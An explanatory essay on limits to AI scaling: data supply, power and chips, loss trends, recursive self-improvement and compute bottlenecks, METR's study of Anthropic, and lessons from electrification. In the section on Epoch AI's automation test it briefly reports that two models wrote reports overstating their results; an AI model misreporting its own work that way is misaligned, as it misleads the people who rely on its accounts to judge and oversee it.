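Language models learn from text, and larger ones need more of it. DeepMind researchers estimated in 2022 that a developer with a fixed amount of compute gets the best predictions by training on about 20 tokens of text for each weight in the network. Later that year, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) forecast in *Will we run out of data?* that developers would probably exhaust the stock of high-quality text, such as books and scientific papers, before 2026. In a 2024 revision, they moved the most likely year to 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032.

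Research from 2023 accounts for much of the change. The first forecast had treated most web text as low quality, but other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than hand-picked collections of books and articles. They also found that a model can learn more by training on the same text several times.

The revised estimate starts with Google's index, which covers about 250 billion pages. An average page contains about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, so the pages hold roughly 440 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues used a range for each of these figures and got a median of 510 trillion. They judged that 10–40% of this was good enough to use, and that repeating it in training would be equivalent to having three to five times as much data. Using 20% of the median and a factor of four gives about 400 trillion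 tokens.

The largest training sets whose size was public in 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Starting from 15 trillion, the formula gives ln(400/15)/ln(2.4), or about 3.7 years, which is late 2027 or early 2028. Other assumptions give these waiting times, counted from 2024:

| Usable stock | Growth of 1.5× a year | Growth of 2.4× a year | Growth of 3× a year |
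|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | 4.7 years | 2.2 years | 1.7 years |
| 400 trillion tokens | 8.1 years | 3.7 years | 3.0 years |
| 1,600 trillion tokens | 11.5 years | 5.3 years | 4.3 years |

If training sets keep growing at the historical rate, a sixteenfold error in the estimated stock of data moves the projected date when developers run out by only about three years. The same error would move the date further if training sets grew more slowly.

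They could also reach it sooner, because developers often train a small model, which is cheaper to run, on far more text than the 20-token rule recommends. With five times as many tokens per weight, a training run with the same compute uses √5, or about 2.2, times as much text, which brings the date forward by roughly a year.

Training doesn't use up text, so developers would still have all 400 trillion tokens after the crossing date. But they could no longer multiply the amount they train on by 2.4 every year.

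### What developers used instead

Paying people to write more would hardly help. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Training on private messages and closed social media might delay the shortage by a year and a half, but would seriously violate people's privacy.

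AI-generated text, known as synthetic data, is much cheaper than text written by people. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But models trained repeatedly on their own output can lose the variety of human writing. Villalobos and colleagues thought synthetic data was most promising in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and discard the bad ones.

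Developers did much of what the paper suggested. In 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, 2.4 times the 15 trillion Meta had used for Llama 3 a year earlier. Some of that text came from PDF documents, and earlier Qwen models had generated some of the rest. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, used a model to reword useful passages so that it could train Kimi K2 on them without repeating identical text. In one test, training on the original text ten times led to 24% correct answers on factual questions, compared with 29% after training once on each of ten rewordings.

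Developers also turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. This requires problems and a way to mark the answers, so it can continue without more web pages.

Better selection of training text also reduced the amount needed. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of training methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. The newer collections made training 12 times as efficient, while the newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used about one two-millionth of GPT-4's training compute, so the proportions could differ for large models.

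Outsiders cannot tell whether the leading companies have reached the predicted data shortage, because the companies no longer publish the size of their training sets. The date forecast in 2022 has passed, and progress has continued. In their revised forecast, Villalobos and colleagues concluded that developers would probably get round the shortage.

### Power, chips and data movement

In 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* applied the method to several inputs at once. The compute used to train the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a training run in 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each input would allow:

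| Input | Operations in the largest possible run |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data, including images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Data movement | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The last row reflects the time that signals take to pass through a model's layers and between chips. Training adjusts the model's weights in a long series of updates, each of which has to finish before the next begins. Developers can process more text in each update, but beyond a certain amount the extra text hardly improves the update.

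Epoch AI expected power to run short first. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 on 16,000 chips, each needing about 1,700 watts including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic to double that efficiency, and training to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or 6 gigawatts.

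American data centres had about 40 gigawatts of capacity. Growth of 15% a year would bring that to 90 by 2030, of which other uses would take 60. If one company held a third of the remaining 30 and used 80% of its share for a single training run, the run would have about 8 gigawatts. That is enough, but Epoch AI's estimate ranged from 2 to 45 gigawatts, so the conclusion that such a run was likely depends on the middle of a very wide range. In a follow-up from Epoch AI, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, Owen (2025) again found that the obstacles looked surmountable.

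The 2026 figures suggest the power estimate was, if anything, cautious. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking of AI data centres put the largest, Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts for its computing equipment alone. Reaching 6 gigawatts by the end of 2030 would take growth of about 54% a year from that level, compared with more than 100% a year from Llama's 27 megawatts. However, a large data centre does not have to use all its power for one training run.

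The International Energy Agency expects data centres worldwide to use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's November 2026 report on the agency's *World Energy Outlook*. Enlit World gives the agency's figure for 2025 as about 485. Use would therefore grow by nearly 16% a year, close to the 15% that Epoch AI assumed for the United States. The agency also reports that slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are holding back construction. Two years earlier, Epoch AI had named packaging and memory as the main constraints on chip supply.

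Chips may be a tighter constraint than the study implied. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If that continued for four years, capacity would rise 46-fold. Training runs growing fourfold a year would become 256 times as large over the same period, so the largest run would need more than five times its present share of the world's chips, unless it lasted longer or used them more efficiently.

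Developers may not want training runs that large. To be on course for 2 × 10²⁹ operations in 2030, the largest run in 2026 should take about 8 × 10²⁶. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, relays Anthropic's disclosure that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶. This doesn't contradict Epoch AI's estimate of what would be feasible, and the largest Claude model may have taken much more. But it shows that a company can release strong models with far less compute than the trend suggests.

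### Is scaling slowing down or speeding up?

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls that headlines in late 2024 declared scaling dead, and that GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February 2025, disappointed many people. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, computer scientist Sara Hooker argues more carefully that adding compute has become a less reliable way to improve AI, since small recent models often beat much larger old ones and techniques applied after the initial training bring large gains with little compute. The November 2026 report of AI100, Stanford's planned century of studies on AI, also says scaling is running into limits.

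The same month, METR published a calculation that seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5 and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model assigns probability p to the actual next token, its loss on that token is −ln(p), and its overall loss is the average across tokens. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4 on a sample of the company's own code, which means the model typically gave the right token a probability of exp(−0.91), or 40%. The typical probability is 47% at a loss of 0.76, where OpenAI's models began to produce major mathematical results.

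Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the usual pattern, in which loss falls predictably as developers add compute. A common form of the law is:

> loss = E + k / Cᵃ

C is compute, k and a are constants, and E is a floor that no model can get below, because some text is unpredictable. Suppose that the floor is 0.60 and that ten times the compute removes 30% of the loss above it. Suppose also that a developer takes three years over the first tenfold increase and six months over the second:

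| Compute | Loss | Fall from the previous row | Time taken | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.90 | | | |
| 10× | 0.81 | 0.09 | 3 years | 0.03 |
| 100× | 0.75 | 0.06 | 6 months | 0.13 |

These numbers are invented, but they show how both sides could be right. Each tenfold increase in compute brings a smaller improvement than the one before, as sceptics of scaling expect, yet loss falls four times as fast per year. Hooker is concerned with how much improvement extra compute brings, while METR measured how quickly loss fell over time at one company.

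Neither is the same as what a model can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. IT之家 gives the figures that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, used to compare OpenAI's models on an index that combines many tests of ability:

| Model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
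| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text best but scored below both reasoning models. Across the industry, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on a similar index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, in the middle of a long period when the prediction loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed.

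That period also makes the factor of seven look more dramatic. Zvi writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. The earlier step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered loss by about 0.08, or roughly half a year's progress at the 2026 rate, so rapid improvement was not new.

A LessWrong user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its initial training, then fixed the problem and benefited from two years of research and unused compute at once. This is compatible with OpenAI's own explanation, which mostly credits long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent the automation of its work by AI. If gw is right, the fall could slow again once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

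The measurements may be slightly off. Zvi notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can alter the loss, and that the test sample is small. But Microsoft's MAI-2 model scored 0.819 on the same sample, about level with GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft presumably did not train on OpenAI's private code, so this is some evidence that the low scores do not come just from training on it.

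The 2026 results refute the claim that initial training had reached its limit in 2024, but not Hooker's argument, because better methods may account for much of the improvement and OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train each model. OpenAI could separate the effects of methods and compute by training a model with its 2024 methods and 2026 compute, then comparing that model's loss with that of its current models.

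## Would research done by AI run into bottlenecks?

OpenAI credits part of its 2026 gains to AI systems that did some of the company's own research. Better AI could speed up AI research, and faster research could produce better AI. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, but they have applied the term to everything from a computer that helps design the next computer to an AI that builds its successor with no human help. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask the narrower question of when AI progress would keep speeding up even if the numbers of researchers and chips stayed the same, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

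I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, made the original argument in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid people at every such activity could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". But Good did not show that the improvements would stay as large from one machine to the next. Suppose the first redesign makes a machine 50% better, the second 25%, the third 12.5% and so on. No number of redesigns would then make it more than about 2.4 times as good as it was at the start.

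For most of the time since 1965, no AI did useful research, so nobody could check which pattern was right. Waiting for evidence was also risky, because a government that wanted to prepare for a sudden acceleration would have to do so before it began. Economists and forecasters therefore used models to argue about the limits of the process.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, described a limit on computers that have many processors working side by side. Some steps in a program have to happen one after another, and extra processors do nothing for those. If a share p of the running time becomes s times as fast, the whole program speeds up by:

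> speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 80 spent thinking and writing code and 20 spent waiting for experiments to finish. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the project takes 28 days, about 3.6 times as fast overall. Even if AI does the first part instantly, the project still takes 20 days. Speeding up 80% of a process, by any amount, can therefore make the whole process at most five times as fast.

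The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the steps of the research stay the same. A researcher who could get code written instantly might run many small tests first and then skip half of the long experiments. That would cut the wait to 10 days and raise the maximum speed-up to ten times. Amdahl's law only limits the speed-up for a given set of steps, so a forecaster also needs to know how far AI could change those steps.

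### Replacing experiments with thought

Economists describe this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. A common model of research output is:

> output = (0.5·L^ρ + 0.5·C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

L is research labour, whether human or AI, and C is the compute available for experiments. (When σ is exactly 1, ρ is zero and the formula becomes √(L·C).) If both inputs start at 1, so does output. The table shows what happens if AI multiplies the labour while compute stays the same:

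| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 × | 1.98 | 5.3 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 × | 2.0 | 8.3 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows, leaving a ceiling of 2^(σ/(1−σ)). The ceiling is extremely sensitive to σ. A forecaster who knew only that σ was between 0.7 and 0.9 could not rule out any ceiling from 5 to 512.

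The Stanford economist Charles Jones expects low elasticities because of what he calls weak links. Producing almost anything takes a chain of tasks, and the output depends mostly on the tasks done worst. If a task makes up 2% of the cost of production and σ is 0.5, an unlimited free supply of it multiplies output by only 1/(1 − 0.02), a gain of about 2%. Computers have made arithmetic billions of times cheaper since the 1950s, yet economic growth in rich countries has not sped up. Jones's argument is weaker if AI can also take over the weak links. He accepts that growth could eventually become very fast once machines do nearly everything, but he expects the last few tasks to delay it.

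Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies a similar model to AI research. AI can do a share α of the tasks and L human researchers do the rest. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output can't exceed:

> L · (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

If α is 0.8 and σ is 0, the ceiling is five times what the researchers could do alone, the same as under Amdahl's law. People no longer have to do four fifths of the work, so they can all concentrate on the last fifth. At σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses for most calculations, the ceiling is 62 times. If AI then learns half of the remaining tasks, the ceiling rises to nearly 370 times.

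### Two estimates of the same number

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the way AI companies spend money. Between 2014 and 2024 compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute can easily replace researchers, the companies should have responded by buying far more of it for each researcher. In the model, compute per researcher grows in proportion to:

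> (wage / price of compute)^σ

If wages double relative to the price of compute, a σ of 2.58 implies six times as much compute per researcher, while a σ of 0 implies no change.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. At that value, AI labour could largely make up for a lack of compute. They then tried a second version of the model, in which research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models had grown so quickly that the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages, even though compute became cheaper. This version gave an estimate of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

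The data cannot settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, although the second version is supposed to measure the effect of that number. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite a separate estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments the other 90%. Getting the ratio wrong by the same factor every year would not bias the results, but such a large disagreement makes it hard to trust that the ratio stayed constant.

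The first estimate is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, it fell to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 implies a ceiling. In the equal-weight model that ceiling is about 325 times, so high that research would probably hit another limit first.

Good's argument depends heavily on whether σ is above or below 1. If it is above 1, AI research could accelerate without more compute, as long as new ideas don't become too much harder to find. If it is below 1, the same acceleration would require ideas to get easier to find as AI improves, so quickly that a fixed number of human researchers could have set off the explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible.

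### When would the process sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid this problem by estimating the strength of the whole loop. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Past data suggest that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient, which adds about 0.065 points to the score. If one extra point makes research 15% more productive, that gain leads to about one further point (15 × 0.065), and the process can sustain itself.

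Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that the real figure has been about 9% since the launch of AI coding agents. One point then leads to about 0.6 of a further point, which leads to about 0.3 more, and the total levels off at around 2.4. They call this a rough calculation. They also find that the return has been rising, so their September result doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

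An acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose that training a model has two necessary stages, each using half of the compute, and that AI is good at improving only the second. Progress would be fast for a while, but once the second stage used almost no compute, the total would have roughly halved and could barely fall further until somebody improved the first. Some improvements also have a clear limit. For example, a program that already uses half of its chips' capacity can become at most twice as fast by using the rest.

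Tadepalli finds that research done by AI can avoid bottlenecks only if AI learns more of the tasks in research and each unit of compute also supplies more AI labour. If AI only learns more tasks, the same compute is spread more thinly over them. If it only becomes more efficient, the tasks that people still do limit progress. Tadepalli estimated a rate of return for each process, and both have to exceed 1. The return for learning tasks, based on METR's time horizons, was 3.45. The return for efficiency was 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52.

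The process sustained itself in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. That figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, the bottleneck that worried Whitfill and Wu. The simulations are more useful for showing what to measure. Knowing only the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing everything else in the model would.

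### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR saw the test scores of unreleased models and data on training and compute, and interviewed about 15 staff members.

On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In a passage that Zvi quotes, METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks was "around twice" as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research,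 though with a lot of uncertainty.

Anthropic staff using its best internal model gave much higher figures for their own work, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. But even if the staff were right, Amdahl's law could explain why the company sped up so much less than they did. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, all the work together would go twice as fast. Making that 55% instantaneous would raise the overall speedup only to 2.2 times, so any large further gain would have to come from the other 45%.

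The exact figure is uncertain for several reasons. The index covers tasks that are easy to mark, and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that one of the models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Allowing for that jump, Ord reads the same scores as a speed-up of about 1.4. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main evidence, only the part Anthropic had let it publish.

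Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. He accepted that withholding this information makes METR's work harder to check. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's researchers disagreed among themselves on some points.

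I think the speed-up is fairly well supported, since there is still one on Ord's reading. AI's share of it is much less certain, because outsiders can see little of the evidence. The timing fits, since the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, but developers were also improving reinforcement learning then.

METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments and data, and saw nothing significant that would prevent further progress within 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so nobody else can examine the part of the study most relevant to Whitfill and Wu's question.

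### Google DeepMind and Epoch AI's test

Three weeks before METR's report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its new model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. According to a Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code. The share of code changes that staff handed entirely to an AI agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, but people still had to contribute to the rest. They also chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training runs had gone wrong.

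DeepMind's internal index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. That 30% increase in pace is at the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with either no acceleration or a moderate one. DeepMind based its conclusion partly on a survey of 12 senior staff.

Google's leaders have sounded less cautious than the safety report. Co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that Gemini models were already helping to create the next Gemini. In an interview that The News International reported in November, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. Neither man gave a measurement, and an AI can help build its successor without speeding up progress.

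Epoch AI gave two models a more demanding task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October. They had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found and that the models had not seen. Each could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they had already encountered the human method.

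This result is compatible with METR's. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant, with people still in charge. An assistant that can run ten experiments overnight is valuable even if it can't tell which ones matter. But if people still have to choose the ideas and check the results, those tasks are weak links in Jones's sense. Epoch AI tried only one invention, so its percentages are weak evidence of how models would do on others.

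### Which bottlenecks are still plausible?

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies the possibility of an intelligence explosion, takes METR's study as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but as only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating.

He divides the loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better AI. He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he used to, because a moderate improvement in AI brought a large increase in useful labour. He also thinks the third is slightly stronger, because progress had become easier for reasons other than AI labour, such as advances in reinforcement learning.

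Compute bottlenecks belong to the second stage. The strongest version of the bottleneck view holds that extra labour makes little difference unless compute also grows faster. At Anthropic, labour sped up and progress roughly doubled, even though the growth of compute did not speed up. Davidson concludes that this rules out the strongest version, which he has seen economists endorse.

In the equal-weight model, a single observed doubling is compatible with very different limits on further speed-up. If AI labour caused the whole speed-up, a doubling requires σ to be at least 0.5, and even a speed-up of 1.3 requires at least 0.27. Either would rule out Whitfill and Wu's second estimate of roughly zero. If σ is 0.5, the maximum speed-up is exactly two, so Anthropic would already have reached it. If σ is 0.8, Anthropic could still go eight times faster, and above 1 there would be no maximum.

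Davidson thinks compute could still become a bottleneck a little later, and says he always found this version of the bottleneck the most plausible. He also thinks it possible that many new algorithms may work only in larger models. Researchers might then find few improvements until they had enough compute to train at a larger scale, however many AIs were working on the problem. He expects full automation to make AI progress two or three times as fast, even without any lasting acceleration.

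A forecaster could tell these views apart by measuring how much each further doubling of AI labour speeds up research. If compute is about to become the bottleneck, each speed-up should be smaller than the one before. Anthropic could test this directly by giving similar research teams different amounts of AI labour and the same compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a much easier check: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

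### Limits outside the laboratory

An AI company can run thousands of experiments inside a data centre, but most other research has to wait for things in the outside world. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagined millions of copies of an AI cleverer than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and asked what would still hold them back. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and hardware takes time to build. Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but little data to test them on. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead, laws and customs restrict what people may do, and nothing can break the laws of physics.

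Amodei thought these factors would severely limit AI at first, but that it would gradually find ways around all of them except the physical laws. He guessed that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, a roughly tenfold speed-up. By Amdahl's law, this is possible only if the delays that nobody can shorten make up at most a tenth of the time progress takes now.

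Clinical trials are the hardest bottleneck to shorten. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only those few days. But testing took months instead of the usual years, because governments paid for the stages to overlap.

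Amodei argued that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so it takes many patients to detect the benefit. The number needed in each group is roughly:

> n = 16 / d²

Here d is the drug's average benefit divided by the normal spread between patients. A trial of a drug with a d of 0.2 needs about 400 patients in each group, but a trial of a drug with three times the effect needs about 44. More effective drugs would therefore make many trials smaller and cheaper. But a trial that measures ten-year survival would still take at least ten years, unless researchers found an earlier sign that regulators trusted.

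Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then researchers connected with Epoch AI, disputed a different part of the essay in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They argued that research accounts for only a modest part of economic growth and requires many skills besides abstract reasoning, including handling equipment and coordinating people. By the time AI could do all of that, they thought, it could also do most other jobs, and doing those jobs would affect the economy more than its discoveries would. The economist Tyler Cowen, who was more pessimistic, guessed in a January 2025 interview that AI would add about half a percentage point to annual growth, because when intelligence becomes plentiful, the people and institutions that have to use it become the constraint.

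Amodei named most of these obstacles himself, so the replies do not refute him. The disagreement is about how quickly AI would get around them, and the speed-up at Anthropic is poor evidence on that question. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. Progress in narrow abilities could accelerate for years without any acceleration in broad ones. In July 2026, Epoch AI proposed estimating development times for one technology at a time, which would at least replace a general guess with a list of specific delays.

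Some of the outside limits also apply to AI research. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, but a chip factory takes years to build. Governments can restrict AI research, and AI companies can decide to slow down. On 12 September, while METR was measuring how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it.

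## What can steam, electricity and other earlier technologies tell us about AI?

Amodei and his critics disagree about how quickly AI will get around obstacles in the outside world, and nobody can measure that yet. Earlier inventions met similar obstacles, so forecasters often look at how long it took to overcome them. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam added almost nothing to British productivity growth before 1830. Its contribution was largest between 1850 and 1870, at about 0.4 percentage points a year. If AI followed the same timetable, its largest gains would not come until the next century. Whether that forecast deserves any weight depends on why steam took so long.

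### How an argument from analogy works

An old petrol car may not start on a freezing morning because the cold thickens its oil and weakens the battery that has to turn the engine over. An electric car has no engine to turn over, so it usually sets off as normal, although a driver switching to one might expect the same trouble because both cars have wheels, a motor and a battery. The cold still weakens the electric car's battery, so it can't go as far.

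To argue well from an analogy, a forecaster lists what the old and new cases have in common, identifies what caused the limit in the old case, and checks whether the same mechanism exists in the new one. Many people only list the similarities. For example, the slogan "data is the new oil" suggests that text will run out as Hubbert expected American oil to, but training on text doesn't use it up the way burning uses up oil.

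The forecaster also has to choose the old case, or a whole set of them, known as a reference class. This choice can decide the answer. Here are three comparisons that people use to judge how fast AI will change the economy:

| Comparison | What happened | Implied wait for AI's large effects |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, and factory productivity surged after 1919 | About 40 years |
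| Nuclear weapons | Chemists discovered fission in December 1938, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs in August 1945 | Under seven years |
| Human intelligence | Modern humans appeared about 300,000 years ago, took up farming about 12,000 years ago and built an industrial economy in the last 300 | Almost none, or an extremely long one, depending on when the clock starts |

The atomic bomb had its effect quickly because one government could build and use it without anyone else changing their habits. Some uses of AI are like this. OpenAI could publish hundreds of mathematical proofs without waiting for other firms to reorganise. But changing the economy requires millions of firms to reorganise. Fission was slow to change the economy, and nuclear power has never supplied much more than a sixth of the world's electricity.

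Epoch AI also mentions a comparison with fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days. This shows that physical things can multiply very fast, but Epoch AI considers it weak evidence about AI and prone to "reference class tennis", in which each side answers one comparison with another. The way to resolve such a dispute is to examine the mechanism, and economists have done this most thoroughly for electricity.

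### Why factories took decades to gain from electricity

In a typical American factory of the 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel turned long iron shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts ran from the shafts to the machines. According to Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, every shaft turned all day even when hardly any machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

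Factory owners first used electricity by replacing the steam engine with a large motor and keeping everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. In the 1890s some factories began to give each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. The largest gains came only when each machine had its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved straight through the factory. They could also change one department without shutting down the rest. Builders could put up lighter, single-storey factories, because the walls no longer had to support heavy shafts.

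Devine's figures for American manufacturing show how late the gains came:

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Change in output per hour over the previous ten years | Change in output per unit of capital over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | +15% | −10% |
| 1909 | 25% | +14% | −15% |
| 1919 | 53% | +12% | −18% |
| 1929 | 78% | +72% | +52% |

Between 1899 and 1919, electric motors' share of factory power rose from a twentieth to more than half, while productivity growth slowed slightly. A forecaster who tracked only the spread of motors would have expected the later surge in productivity much too early.

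The Stanford economist Paul David made this case famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), an article about why productivity in the United States was growing slowly even as computers spread. He pointed out that an observer in 1900 was about as far in time from Edison's lamp of 1879 as David's readers were from the first microprocessor. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery in 1900, so it would have been a mistake to dismiss electricity then.

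David's main explanation for the delay was that the old factories still worked. Suppose a steam-powered factory costs $100,000 a year to run, while an electric one would cost $75,000 a year to run plus $40,000 a year to pay off its construction. A newcomer who has to build a factory anyway should choose electricity. But an owner who has already paid for a steam-powered factory would spend $115,000 a year instead of $100,000 after switching, and does better to wait until the old factory wears out.

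Knowledge was also scarce. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) quotes David's explanation that architects and engineers had to work out the details in many kinds of factory before enough of them knew how to design one around unit drive.

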